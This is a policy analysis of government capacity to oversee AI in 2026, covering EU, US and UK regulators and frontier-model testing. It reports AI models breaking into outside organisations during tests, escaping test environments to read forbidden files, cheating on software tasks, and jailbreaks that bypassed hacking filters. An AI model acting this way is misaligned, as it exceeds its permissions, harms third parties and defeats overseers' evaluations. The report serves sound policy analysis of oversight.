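The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations during tests. According to a Euronews story cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had sent documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The news agency dpa-AFX reported the requests on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). News came in November that the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected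 the EU, and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

These are good questions, and they suggest that somebody competent had read the earlier documents. Whether anyone could check the answers is less clear.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By early December the Commission had sent several rounds of formal requests, but it had announced no evaluation of a model, opened no formal proceedings and imposed no fine.

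### What four months without a fine can show

The absence of a fine by December is almost no guide to whether the Office has enough staff. Even a well-staffed agency needs time to get from a request to a fine, and a company has the right to defend itself. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining similar powers over large online platforms in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. If it opens cases against OpenAI or Anthropic around the turn of the year, it will have moved about as fast with fewer people.

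The Office has not announced any evaluations, which is a little more informative but also weak evidence. It is supposed to ask for information before it tests a model, and it might keep a test confidential while a case is open. Still, it could have tested publicly available models at any time since 2024 without special powers, as the US centre did with DeepSeek's, and a published report would have shown outsiders what its testers can do.

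Other explanations have nothing to do with staff. The Act exempts research and, in general, testing before a model's release. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The incidents also happened before 2 August, which may give the companies another argument. Both are legal questions that more testers would not settle, but good lawyers might, and the Commission already has plenty of them.

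Politics could slow enforcement as well. The New York Times reported in September that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate AI more strongly, because doing so might hurt the economy and relations with other countries. President Trump has objected to large EU fines on American technology companies. The Office is part of the Commission, so it cannot impose a fine that the commissioners don't want, even if it has good evidence.

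Outsiders will learn more from how the Commission handles the replies. If it publishes its own evaluation or makes a company accept a specific, testable commitment, its technical staff are probably good enough to handle at least a few hard cases. If it keeps sending questions through 2027 and closes cases based on the companies' own documents, a shortage of testers will be a much more likely explanation than it was in December 2026.

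## What happens when existing agencies and states get AI duties without money?

The EU AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but the AI Act leaves most other AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to authorities in the 27 member states. US federal agencies, US state governments and British regulators have also taken on AI duties on top of their existing work, mostly with little or no new money. They usually managed to name an official or publish a plan, though often late. Work that needed specialists went more slowly, and the EU has postponed the largest part of it until at least December 2027.

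| Group | Main duty | Money that came with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU member states | Name national authorities by 2 August 2025 and give them adequate resources | National budgets have to pay | 9 of 27 had named both required authorities by June 2026 |
| US federal agencies | Publish AI plans and lists of their own AI systems | Mostly existing budgets | Researchers could confirm fewer than 40% of 45 early requirements |
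| US states | Receive developers' incident reports and enforce safety laws | No appropriation in California's law | California's duties began in January 2026; New York's begin in January 2027 |
| UK regulators | Apply five AI principles in their own fields | £10 million, announced in 2024 | Regulators published plans, but MPs called the money insufficient |

### Most EU countries missed the deadline

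Article 70 of the AI Act requires member states to give their national authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources", but it doesn't specify a budget or number of staff. The authorities must have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety, and few people know all of these well.

Every EU country needs at least two kinds of authority, as the Future of Life Institute explains in its tracker of national designations. A market surveillance authority investigates AI systems and enforces the rules. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify some high-risk systems. The market surveillance authority has the harder job. It can demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to it, according to the European Commission's *Market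 Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most countries were behind schedule a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. Many had announced nothing or had announced a choice without putting it into law. Seven months after the deadline, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted only eight countries on the Commission's official list of contact points. The list still had eight in mid-April, and three of those were waiting for a final national decision.

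As of 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had named both kinds of authority, 12 that had a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six that had named neither. These figures look slightly better than the Commission's, but they measure something different, because the Commission lists the single authority in each country that deals with the public and other governments. Only five countries appear both on the Commission's list and among the institute's nine.

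The institute's count is probably more reliable. It includes Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which were all missing from the Commission's list in April. The Commission also still described Slovenia's choice as pending five months after the Slovenian law took effect. Germany's law followed on 29 July, bringing the institute's total to at least ten a year after the deadline.

Even where the law names an authority, people may not know where to complain. The institute says a Danish law put the Agency for Digital Government in charge from August 2025. Yet a year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had no designated national supervisor and no route for complaints. The Danish law may have covered only the parts of the Act that already applied in 2025, which would explain the contradiction. Either way, Denmark should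 not be counted as having finished setting up its oversight.

Governments did much better at another of the Act's requirements, identifying the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities. These bodies may request documents about high-risk AI systems. All 27 countries had identified theirs by June 2026. Austria listed 19 and Belgium 20, although neither country had yet named a market surveillance authority. Listing an existing body costs almost nothing, but the body may have nobody who can understand the documents it is now entitled to see.

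The Commission can start an infringement procedure against a country that names no authority, and the case can end in the EU's highest court. Inadequate resources are harder to prove, because a court would have trouble deciding whether an authority with four engineers should have had twelve.

### Germany estimated the cost before finding the money

Germany has published detailed estimates of the staff it needs. The government sent its bill to implement the EU AI Act to parliament on 9 March 2026. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) acknowledges that countries had to finish such laws by 2 August 2025. When the law took effect, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), which regulates energy and telecommunications networks, became the main market surveillance authority, the contact point and the body that receives complaints.

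The costs appear in a report by the Bundestag's budget committee. Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues (2026), in *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses*, estimate what each federal body would need:

| Federal body | Additional posts | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 45 | €13.1m |
| Federal Office for Information Security | 13 | €2.5m |
| Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector | 8 | €1.5m |
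| Data protection commissioner | No figure | €1.0m |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 | €1.0m |

The four German bodies with staffing figures need 71 posts between them, which happens to be the number of people the EU AI Office had in its two enforcement units in August 2026. Unlike the AI Office's enforcement staff, the German staff will mostly look at AI systems in particular uses, from machinery to credit checks, and not at the general-purpose models underlying them.

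About half of the Bundesnetzagentur's €13.1 million would go on running costs, especially IT, a test environment where companies can try out AI systems under supervision, and a link to the EU's database. The other half would pay for 35.2 specialist and 9.8 support posts, at about €147,000 each including overheads. That is roughly half what the Institute for Progress assumes for an employee of the US testing centre. It may be enough for lawyers and product inspectors, who will do much of the work, but it makes it hard to compete for people who can examine a complicated AI system.

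These posts were an estimate of need, not an appropriation. The budget committee wanted the ministries to offset the extra money and posts within their own budgets, and left the details to later budget negotiations, but the agency's new powers took effect at once. Until the new posts are budgeted and filled, the agency can do the work only by taking people from other tasks.

The German states, or Länder, have a stronger complaint. The committee put the law's yearly cost to all levels of government at €49.4 million, on a different accounting basis from the table. The Länder and their municipalities would bear €33.1 million, or two-thirds. If the 16 Länder split that equally, each would pay about €2.1 million a year, enough for 14 people at the Bundesnetzagentur's cost per post.

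The Bundesrat, which represents the Länder in federal lawmaking, argued in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026) that the bill creates duplicate structures. Authorities that already check products such as machinery would also have to check the AI in them, and each Land would supervise its own public bodies' use of AI. The Bundesrat wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to take over the product checks and the Länder to be able to hand over the supervision of their public bodies by treaty.

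Its best argument is that if the federal government and every Land build up the same expertise at once, they compete for the same few specialists and may still reach different conclusions. For example, the Länder develop tax software together, and one Land writes a program that all of them use. Under the bill, up to 16 authorities could have had to assess the same program.

The Bundestag responded mainly with more coordination. Its digital affairs committee added a joint federal and Länder committee, and gave the Bundesnetzagentur's coordination centre a larger role in providing training and advice on inspections. It also moved the supervision of some insurance and investment brokers to the agency, which gained two more posts. These changes could save the Länder some duplicated effort, but their estimated yearly cost stayed at €33,099,000 after the amendments, so the Bundestag evidently did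 not expect large savings.

### Ireland used 15 bodies and Spain built one first

Ireland gave the work to 15 existing bodies, with the enterprise minister as the contact point, and later added a coordinator. President Connolly signed the law creating the AI Office of Ireland on 21 July 2026, and Paul Byrne became its first chief executive, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). The government had appointed a chairwoman and board by 5 August, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026).

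In an editorial that month, The Irish Times (2026) described the Irish approach as "spreading the burden widely". A good argument for this approach is that a health regulator already knows how hospitals use medical devices and can learn about the AI in them, whereas a new AI agency would have to learn about medicine. But AI expertise is hard to divide among 15 bodies. If each hires a single specialist, that person may have no colleague to check their work, and none of the bodies can run a large investigation alone. The new office could solve much of this if it has a technical team that the others can borrow, but not if it only arranges meetings.

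Several other countries have chosen or proposed a similar arrangement. Finland has divided the work among existing authorities, including its energy and medicines agencies. A Dutch draft law names ten authorities, and a Latvian government report suggests 12 to 14. Cyprus instead gave all the main roles to its communications commissioner. A small country may well get more from one competent team than from a dozen part-time ones, especially at first.

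Spain created a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the AI Act became law, which gave it longer than most countries to recruit and train people. This early start was an advantage, but Spain did not have a complete system by the deadline. In April 2026 the Commission still listed the agency's role as contact point as pending, and in June Spain had named its notifying authority only in a draft law.

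### The EU postponed the rules that need the most staff

The largest part of the national authorities' work was due to begin on 2 August 2026, when the Act's rules for many high-risk systems were to start applying. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An amendment postponing the rules entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

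The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to high-risk AI built into products from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. This is sensible, because inspectors need standards too. But when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it also mentioned that countries had been slow to designate their authorities. Governments that missed their own deadline therefore contributed to the delay.

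National authorities could use the extra time to recruit and train staff before the difficult cases arrive, but finance ministries may see less urgency. A minister who asks for 45 posts in next year's budget now has to explain why an agency needs them before the main rules apply. The agency needs them early because recruitment is slow, as the EU AI Office found, and an authority that starts hiring in late 2027 will not be ready by December.

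Other duties under the Act already apply. Its bans on certain uses of AI, such as some forms of social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and since August 2026 chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to a machine. In a country without a working authority, nobody is enforcing these rules.

### Data protection authorities grew, but it took years

The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, requires each country to give its data protection authority the people, money and premises it needs, much like Article 70 of the AI Act does for AI regulators. The results are the best available guide to what may happen under the AI Act, because in both cases the EU wrote the rules and left countries to pay for enforcement.

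Ireland had the hardest task, because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there and the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most cases against them. According to its annual reports, the commission's budget grew from less than €2 million in 2014 to more than €26 million in 2023. By then it had about 200 staff and received about 11,000 new cases a year from the public, or more than 50 for each employee. Staff had to answer these cases as well as investigate large companies, though most were far simpler than such an investigation.

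Enforcement increased slowly after the money arrived. The commission first fined a large technology company under the new law in December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000. In May 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion. It would have been fair to call the commission too weak for its job in 2020, but that was much harder to argue by 2023. Still, the largest penalties had been mostly theoretical for five years.

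*GDPR in Practice* (2024), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, describes similar problems elsewhere. Researchers interviewed 70 people from data protection authorities in all 27 member states. Many said that they were short of money and staff, and that complaints took up so much time that they could start few investigations of their own. Interviews are a weak way to measure a shortage, because most officials would probably say they need more money. The point about complaints is more convincing, since the authorities have to deal with them and can put off almost everything else.

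AI authorities could easily end up in the same position. They too must accept complaints from anyone, and someone refused a job or a loan has a reason to complain. An authority's few specialists might spend all their time on these cases and never examine a widely used system that harms people who don't know it. Some countries plan to give the AI work to the same overstretched bodies. Luxembourg's draft law names the country's data protection commission as the main AI authority, and the Dutch draft gives the data protection authority a coordinating role.

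### What US federal agencies did with earlier AI orders

US agencies have had AI duties for longer than European ones, although most of those US duties concern the government's own use of AI rather than the supervision of AI companies. In 2019 and 2020, President Trump issued two executive orders on AI, and Congress passed the AI in Government Act. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) divided these three texts into 45 requirements and searched for public evidence that officials had carried out each one.

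They could confirm fewer than 40% of them. They then checked whether up to 220 agencies had published their required lists of AI uses. Nearly half had not, including some that were clearly using machine learning. An earlier version of the research, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), found that 88% of the agencies examined had not published a required plan for regulating AI in their field.

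The method probably understates what agencies did, because officials may have done some of the work without publishing it. But the lists and plans were supposed to be public, so a missing one is good evidence that the agency didn't meet its duty. The researchers suspected that agencies lacked both resources and senior leadership. For the lists, leadership seems more important. A large department can pay someone to ask its offices what software they use, whereas a plan to regulate AI in medicine or transport takes expertise that the department may not have.

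Compliance improved after that, at least formally. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* that 20 of 23 large agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but 15 of the 20 lists were incomplete or inaccurate. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. This is common when a duty comes with a deadline but no extra staff, because a poor list is easier to produce on time than a good one.

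A later audit found much better results. In September 2024, the Government Accountability Office reported that agencies had carried out all 13 requirements for managing AI and recruiting experts that President Biden's October 2023 executive order had set for completion by March 2024. This suggests that agencies do sometimes carry out duties that come without money. But the tasks were mostly administrative, such as setting up a council, issuing guidance and making it easier to hire people. A few central offices could do most of this with the staff they had, and the White House was paying close attention.

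The workload has grown since. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the same auditors found that the number of AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 to 282. Officials named limited technical resources and budgets among their difficulties. In September 2025 the auditors counted 94 AI requirements that applied to or affected the whole government. An agency that could barely keep a list of 20 systems may struggle to check 100, even if the requirements stay the same.

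### Chief AI officers with two jobs

In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to name a chief AI officer within 60 days. The Trump administration kept the position when it rewrote the guidance in April 2025. Both versions let agencies choose an official who already had another job, so they could comply without creating a new post.

Several US agencies gave the job of chief AI officer to officials who already had other duties. Eric Hysen held it at the Department of Homeland Security while also serving as chief information officer. NASA gave it to its chief data officer, David Salvagnini, and the General Services Administration gave it to its chief data scientist, Zach Whitman. These were reasonable appointments, because someone who already controls an agency's data or computers can get things done that a newcomer without a budget cannot. But these officials have to divide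 their time, and one responsible for keeping a department's computers running will usually deal with a failed payroll system before a review of its AI.

The number of chief AI officers is therefore poor evidence of capacity. The number of people who work for each officer, and the hours a week the officer spends on AI, would be more useful.

### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, reports of serious AI incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A large developer normally has 15 days to report an incident, and must also send the office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

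The Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, so it is used to receiving urgent reports and passing them to the right people. That may be what matters most in the first hours of an AI incident. But someone also has to judge whether a developer's description of an incident makes sense, and emergency planners have had little reason to learn how. The law appropriates no money. If the office has to pay for a few AI specialists from its existing budget, they will compete for funding with fire and flood work, and the state could reasonably put the fires first.

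The law also describes CalCompute, a public computing project intended to give researchers and others access to computing power for AI. A group of experts would first design it. That part of the law takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it, so passing SB 53 did not create even the planning group. By writing this condition into the law, legislators were at least open about CalCompute having no money yet. The Office of Emergency Services has no such condition to protect it and must carry out its duty whether or not the legislature funds the work.

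The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have sent safety incident reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency services division. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, she and legislators had agreed to send them to a new AI office in the Department of Financial Services instead. From January 2027, large developers will have to report safety incidents to that office within 72 hours.

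The department is better suited to this work than an emergency agency. It has supervised banks and insurers for years and has enforced its own cybersecurity rules on them since 2017, so it knows how to question a company that has had an incident. It also has experience charging companies for the cost of supervising them. It will still need people who understand frontier models, and will have to compete for them with New York's banks and technology companies.

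Both states have given themselves an easier job than the EU's. Their laws mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report what goes wrong. As in Brussels, a small team can read those documents but not test whether they are true. A reporting law can still be useful when few staff oversee it, because a company takes a legal risk by lying in an official report that it would not take by lying in a blog post. But that risk deters lying only if the company thinks someone might notice.

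### £10 million for Britain's regulators

In March 2023 the British government decided not to create a general AI regulator. Its white paper *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to challenge decisions. Regulators had no new legal duty to follow the principles. In February 2024 the government offered them £10 million to develop AI skills and tools, and asked leading regulators to publish their plans by the end of April.

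The sum was a tenth of what the government had given its testing institute the year before. If a dozen regulators had shared it equally, each would have received about £830,000, enough to employ three people for a year at the institute's average cost. The whole sum could pay for a useful training programme or a shared team that visited each regulator in turn, but not for a permanent technical team in each one.

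Regulators including Ofcom, which oversees communications, and the Information Commissioner's Office published their plans. The Equality and Human Rights Commission pointed out in its plan that its budget had been £17.1 million since 2016. This is a particular problem for the commission because AI systems can discriminate in any sector, so the same budget has to cover hiring, housing, policing and many other areas.

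In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient" in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, comparing it with the British revenues of leading AI companies. The comparison shows how unequal the two sides' resources are, but a regulator's budget should depend on how many systems it has to check and how hard they are to check. The government could have worked that out from a review of gaps in regulators' powers and skills, but Narayan knew of none covering AI as a whole.

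Regulators face constraints other than money. The Financial Conduct Authority raises its budget from the firms it regulates and has far more money than the equality commission. But in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance, and warned that this could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It wanted the regulators to run stress tests based on AI failures and to explain how existing consumer rules apply to AI, both of which a well-funded regulator can afford.

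The equality commission would probably do more about AI if it had more money, but the financial regulators mainly need a clear instruction and a deadline. Dividing another £10 million equally among them would give the commission too little and make almost no difference to the financial regulators.

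## Who tested the most capable models of 2026, and did governments listen?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks that exploited them. American, British and European officials needed to know how dangerous it was, but they had very different means of finding out. Over the next few months the UK institute did most of the government testing that became public, while the US president's advisers made the biggest decisions. The EU had to wait for a company to offer it access.

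| Date in 2026 | Event | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected partners | Anthropic |
| By 15 April | The UK institute announces its evaluation of the model | UK institute |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Export controls lead Anthropic to switch off both models | Commerce Department, under pressure from the president's advisers |
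| 26 June | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5; OpenAI opens a limited preview of GPT-5.6 | US government; OpenAI |
| 30 June | The export controls end | Commerce Department |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | OpenAI, after a government delay |
| September | News breaks that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before release | Anthropic |

### April: Anthropic limits its own model

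Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. In one test they gave the model 50 kinds of crash in an old version of Firefox and asked it to build a working attack from them. An earlier Anthropic model had managed such attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), though almost every success relied on the same two flaws. The company decided to offer the model only to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's safety policy did not require this, and there is no sign that any government did.

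In a system card, a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and tests. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic thanks outside testers, including "government organizations", but doesn't name any government body in the sections on their work. One unnamed group found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, but that it failed against a simulated industrial control system. The group was almost certainly the UK institute, because OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes the group's conclusion about small networks with weak security, nearly word for word, and attributes it to the institute.

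The institute soon identified itself. McCann (2026) reported on 15 April, in *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*, that the institute had announced an independent evaluation of the model. British ministers therefore had their own experts' assessment about a week after Anthropic's announcement.

The US government was less prepared. The White House hastily set up a task force of several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting, according to the Institute for Progress. Weeks later, the cyber defence agency CISA, which helps protect the country's critical infrastructure, still did not have access to Mythos, although Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business were already taking part in Glasswing.

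A lack of money is a poor explanation for CISA's problem, though the Institute for Progress uses this episode to argue for a bigger budget for the US centre. CISA needed someone to approve its access to the model and a secure way to use it, neither of which should cost much. It is unclear whether Anthropic, the White House or CISA's own procedures delayed that access.

The news about Mythos prompted Piotr Müller to ask the European Commission about its technical capacity. By the time Virkkunen answered in June, Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández. ENISA supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, so the Office may have learned something indirectly. But there is no public evidence that the Office obtained access to the model itself, and it had no power to demand access until August.

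### June: the export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. Fable 5, the public version, had filters to block help with hacking and dangerous biology. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

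The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind, and noted Anthropic's complaint that the government had not given detailed written support for its position.

The order came after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested whether eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit, and all eight could. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from older models.

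Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result and designed the comparison, but a government testing centre can check such a claim. The US centre could have run the same requests on the other models within days, at little cost, and told the decision-makers whether Fable 5 had revealed anything new.

The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. But according to Transformer, the evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but it came out of a struggle among people the president listens to, including Susie Wiles, his chief of staff; Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary; David Sacks, previously the White House's lead adviser on AI; and several business leaders. Fall was not among the seven officials Politico named as taking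 part in the early discussions. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

The centre may have had more influence on the decision to lift the controls. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stopped more harmless coding requests. The company says the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Meanwhile, Bessent and Wiles were pressing the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he cited an evaluation by the department's export control bureau, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The bureau may have relied on the centre's tests, but the public cannot tell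 whether it did.

The only public account of the centre's conclusions about Fable 5 therefore comes from the company that made the model. Officials had stopped the centre's model reports that month. If the centre's researchers doubted the safeguards or thought the original order was unnecessary, they had no way to say so publicly.

### No agreed measure of a dangerous bypass

Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to judge the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a minor jailbreak may only unlock something that was never very dangerous. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

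After the controls ended, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they need, and how easily someone could discover them. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first of these, based on Anthropic's evidence. Officials who accepted that score would have had a weak case for taking the model away from everyone.

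Anthropic is drafting this framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. NIST, the centre's parent agency, traditionally sets common measures, so the centre was an obvious body to lead the work. Companies should contribute because they know a lot about jailbreaks, but if they write the scale, they also influence which discoveries will count as serious enough for a government to act.

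The executive order of 2 June was meant to make the process more orderly, though Fable 5 came out only a week later. Under the order, participating developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The NSA's director helps set the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch mistakes in this arrangement. It recommends having federally funded research centres check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. This would take longer, but the June episode is a good reason to get a second technical opinion before ministers or presidential advisers get involved.

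### The delay of GPT-5.6

Transformer reports that the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and that the centre was again only peripherally involved. OpenAI published a system card and opened a limited preview on 26 June, according to the security company NeuralTrust, and the general release followed on 9 July. The public record does not show how much of that 13-day gap the government caused.

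OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does not mention the delay or the US centre, but discusses the UK institute at length. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the family's three models, completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in seven out of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5. The institute judged that the model could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once inside them.

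The institute's testers also attacked the safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI improved them in response. The testers found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. They had help that real attackers would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and the reasoning of the system that enforced them. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

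This looks more serious than the problem with Fable 5, for which Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak by the end of June. Yet Fable 5 went offline for more than two weeks, while GPT-5.6 was released normally after a short delay. The difference may be justified, since Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which had exceptional hacking skills, and OpenAI made its fixes before general release. But the government has not published reasoning that would let outsiders compare the two decisions.

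The institute also had an early warning about its own procedures from these tests. During a task that was impossible to complete, GPT-5.6 ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. The card describing this came out nearly three weeks before the institute discovered that agents in its July test had acted against real targets.

### What the system cards say about the US centre

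The cards for the summer models broadly support Transformer's observation that companies credited the UK institute, but not the US centre, with finding vulnerabilities. The two April cards complicate that observation.

| System card | US centre | UK institute | Some of the private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Not named in the sections on outside tests | Not named there, but probably did the hacking tests | METR, Epoch AI, Andon Labs |
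| GPT-5.5, 23 April | Biology and hacking tests | Hacking and safeguards tests | SecureBio, Irregular |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | No section of its own | Four sections | METR, Andon Labs |
| GPT-5.6, 9 July | Not mentioned | Four sections | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has sections on the UK institute's tests of hacking ability, safeguards, alignment and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. The institute's four sections in the GPT-5.6 card cover the same subjects. Transformer's comparison therefore holds for those models if "vulnerabilities" means weaknesses in the models and their safeguards rather than flaws in other software.

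In April, however, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 did mention the US centre. OpenAI had given it a near-final version of the model and another that refused fewer requests. The centre worked with other parts of the government to test whether the models could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. It found no broad increase in dangerous ability compared with a version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse. Its hacking experts found a marginal improvement over an earlier OpenAI model.

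So two months before Fable 5 came out, the US centre had deep access to a leading model and the skill to use it, and it is unlikely to have lost that skill by June. The order to stop publishing better explains why the centre disappeared from the cards. But that order concerned the centre's own reports, and there is no evidence that officials told companies to leave out its results. The centre may also have started passing its findings to companies or the NSA in confidence.

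Timing may explain why Anthropic's card doesn't include the centre's results. If the centre tested Fable 5 only days before the model went offline, the results could have come too late for a document dated 9 June. Anthropic corrected the card on 11 and 25 June, but none of the listed changes concerned American government tests. It didn't have to add them, since a developer decides what goes into its own card.

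The two offices also did different work. For GPT-5.5, the centre measured what the model could do, while the UK institute also tried to break its safeguards. Testers who spend weeks looking for jailbreaks will report more weaknesses than testers who measure a model's knowledge of biology, so a count of vulnerabilities would favour the UK institute even if both teams were equally good.

The UK institute's larger staff probably explains some of the difference, because running several rounds of attacks on one model and testing its alignment and reasoning takes many skilled people. The cards are good evidence that the institute did more of the testing that companies were willing to describe, but much weaker evidence that the US centre found nothing.

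### September: Anthropic keeps a model from Britain

The UK institute's close relationship with developers did not guarantee it access to their models. Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reported on 10 September in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision worried officials in Whitehall and at the institute.

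Anthropic had outsiders test Mythos 5.1 without the UK institute. Anthropic's card for the model describes how an unnamed partner saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to access. The company rated the incident as low in severity.

The break seems to have been short, because the institute started testing the next generation of models in October. By then, though, it had missed at least one chance to examine a leading model before the public or selected customers used it. The June export controls had already exposed another weakness in Britain's position. Anthropic mentioned no exemption for allied governments in its account, and when Washington first eased the controls on Mythos 5, only some American organisations regained access.

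### Companies and the testers they choose

Companies did most of the known testing themselves. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, or a tenth of the US centre's yearly appropriation, for one kind of test on one family of models. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its hacking safeguards by moving staff from other teams, which no government office could do so quickly.

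The companies also brought in private evaluators. For GPT-5.6, these included the following, according to OpenAI:

- SecureBio, a non-profit, concluded that the model could substantially help some people with biology, including laboratory experts with little computing experience.
- Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges based on finding unknown flaws in current products.
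- METR found that the model cheated on its software tasks so often that it did not consider its usual measure of ability reliable.

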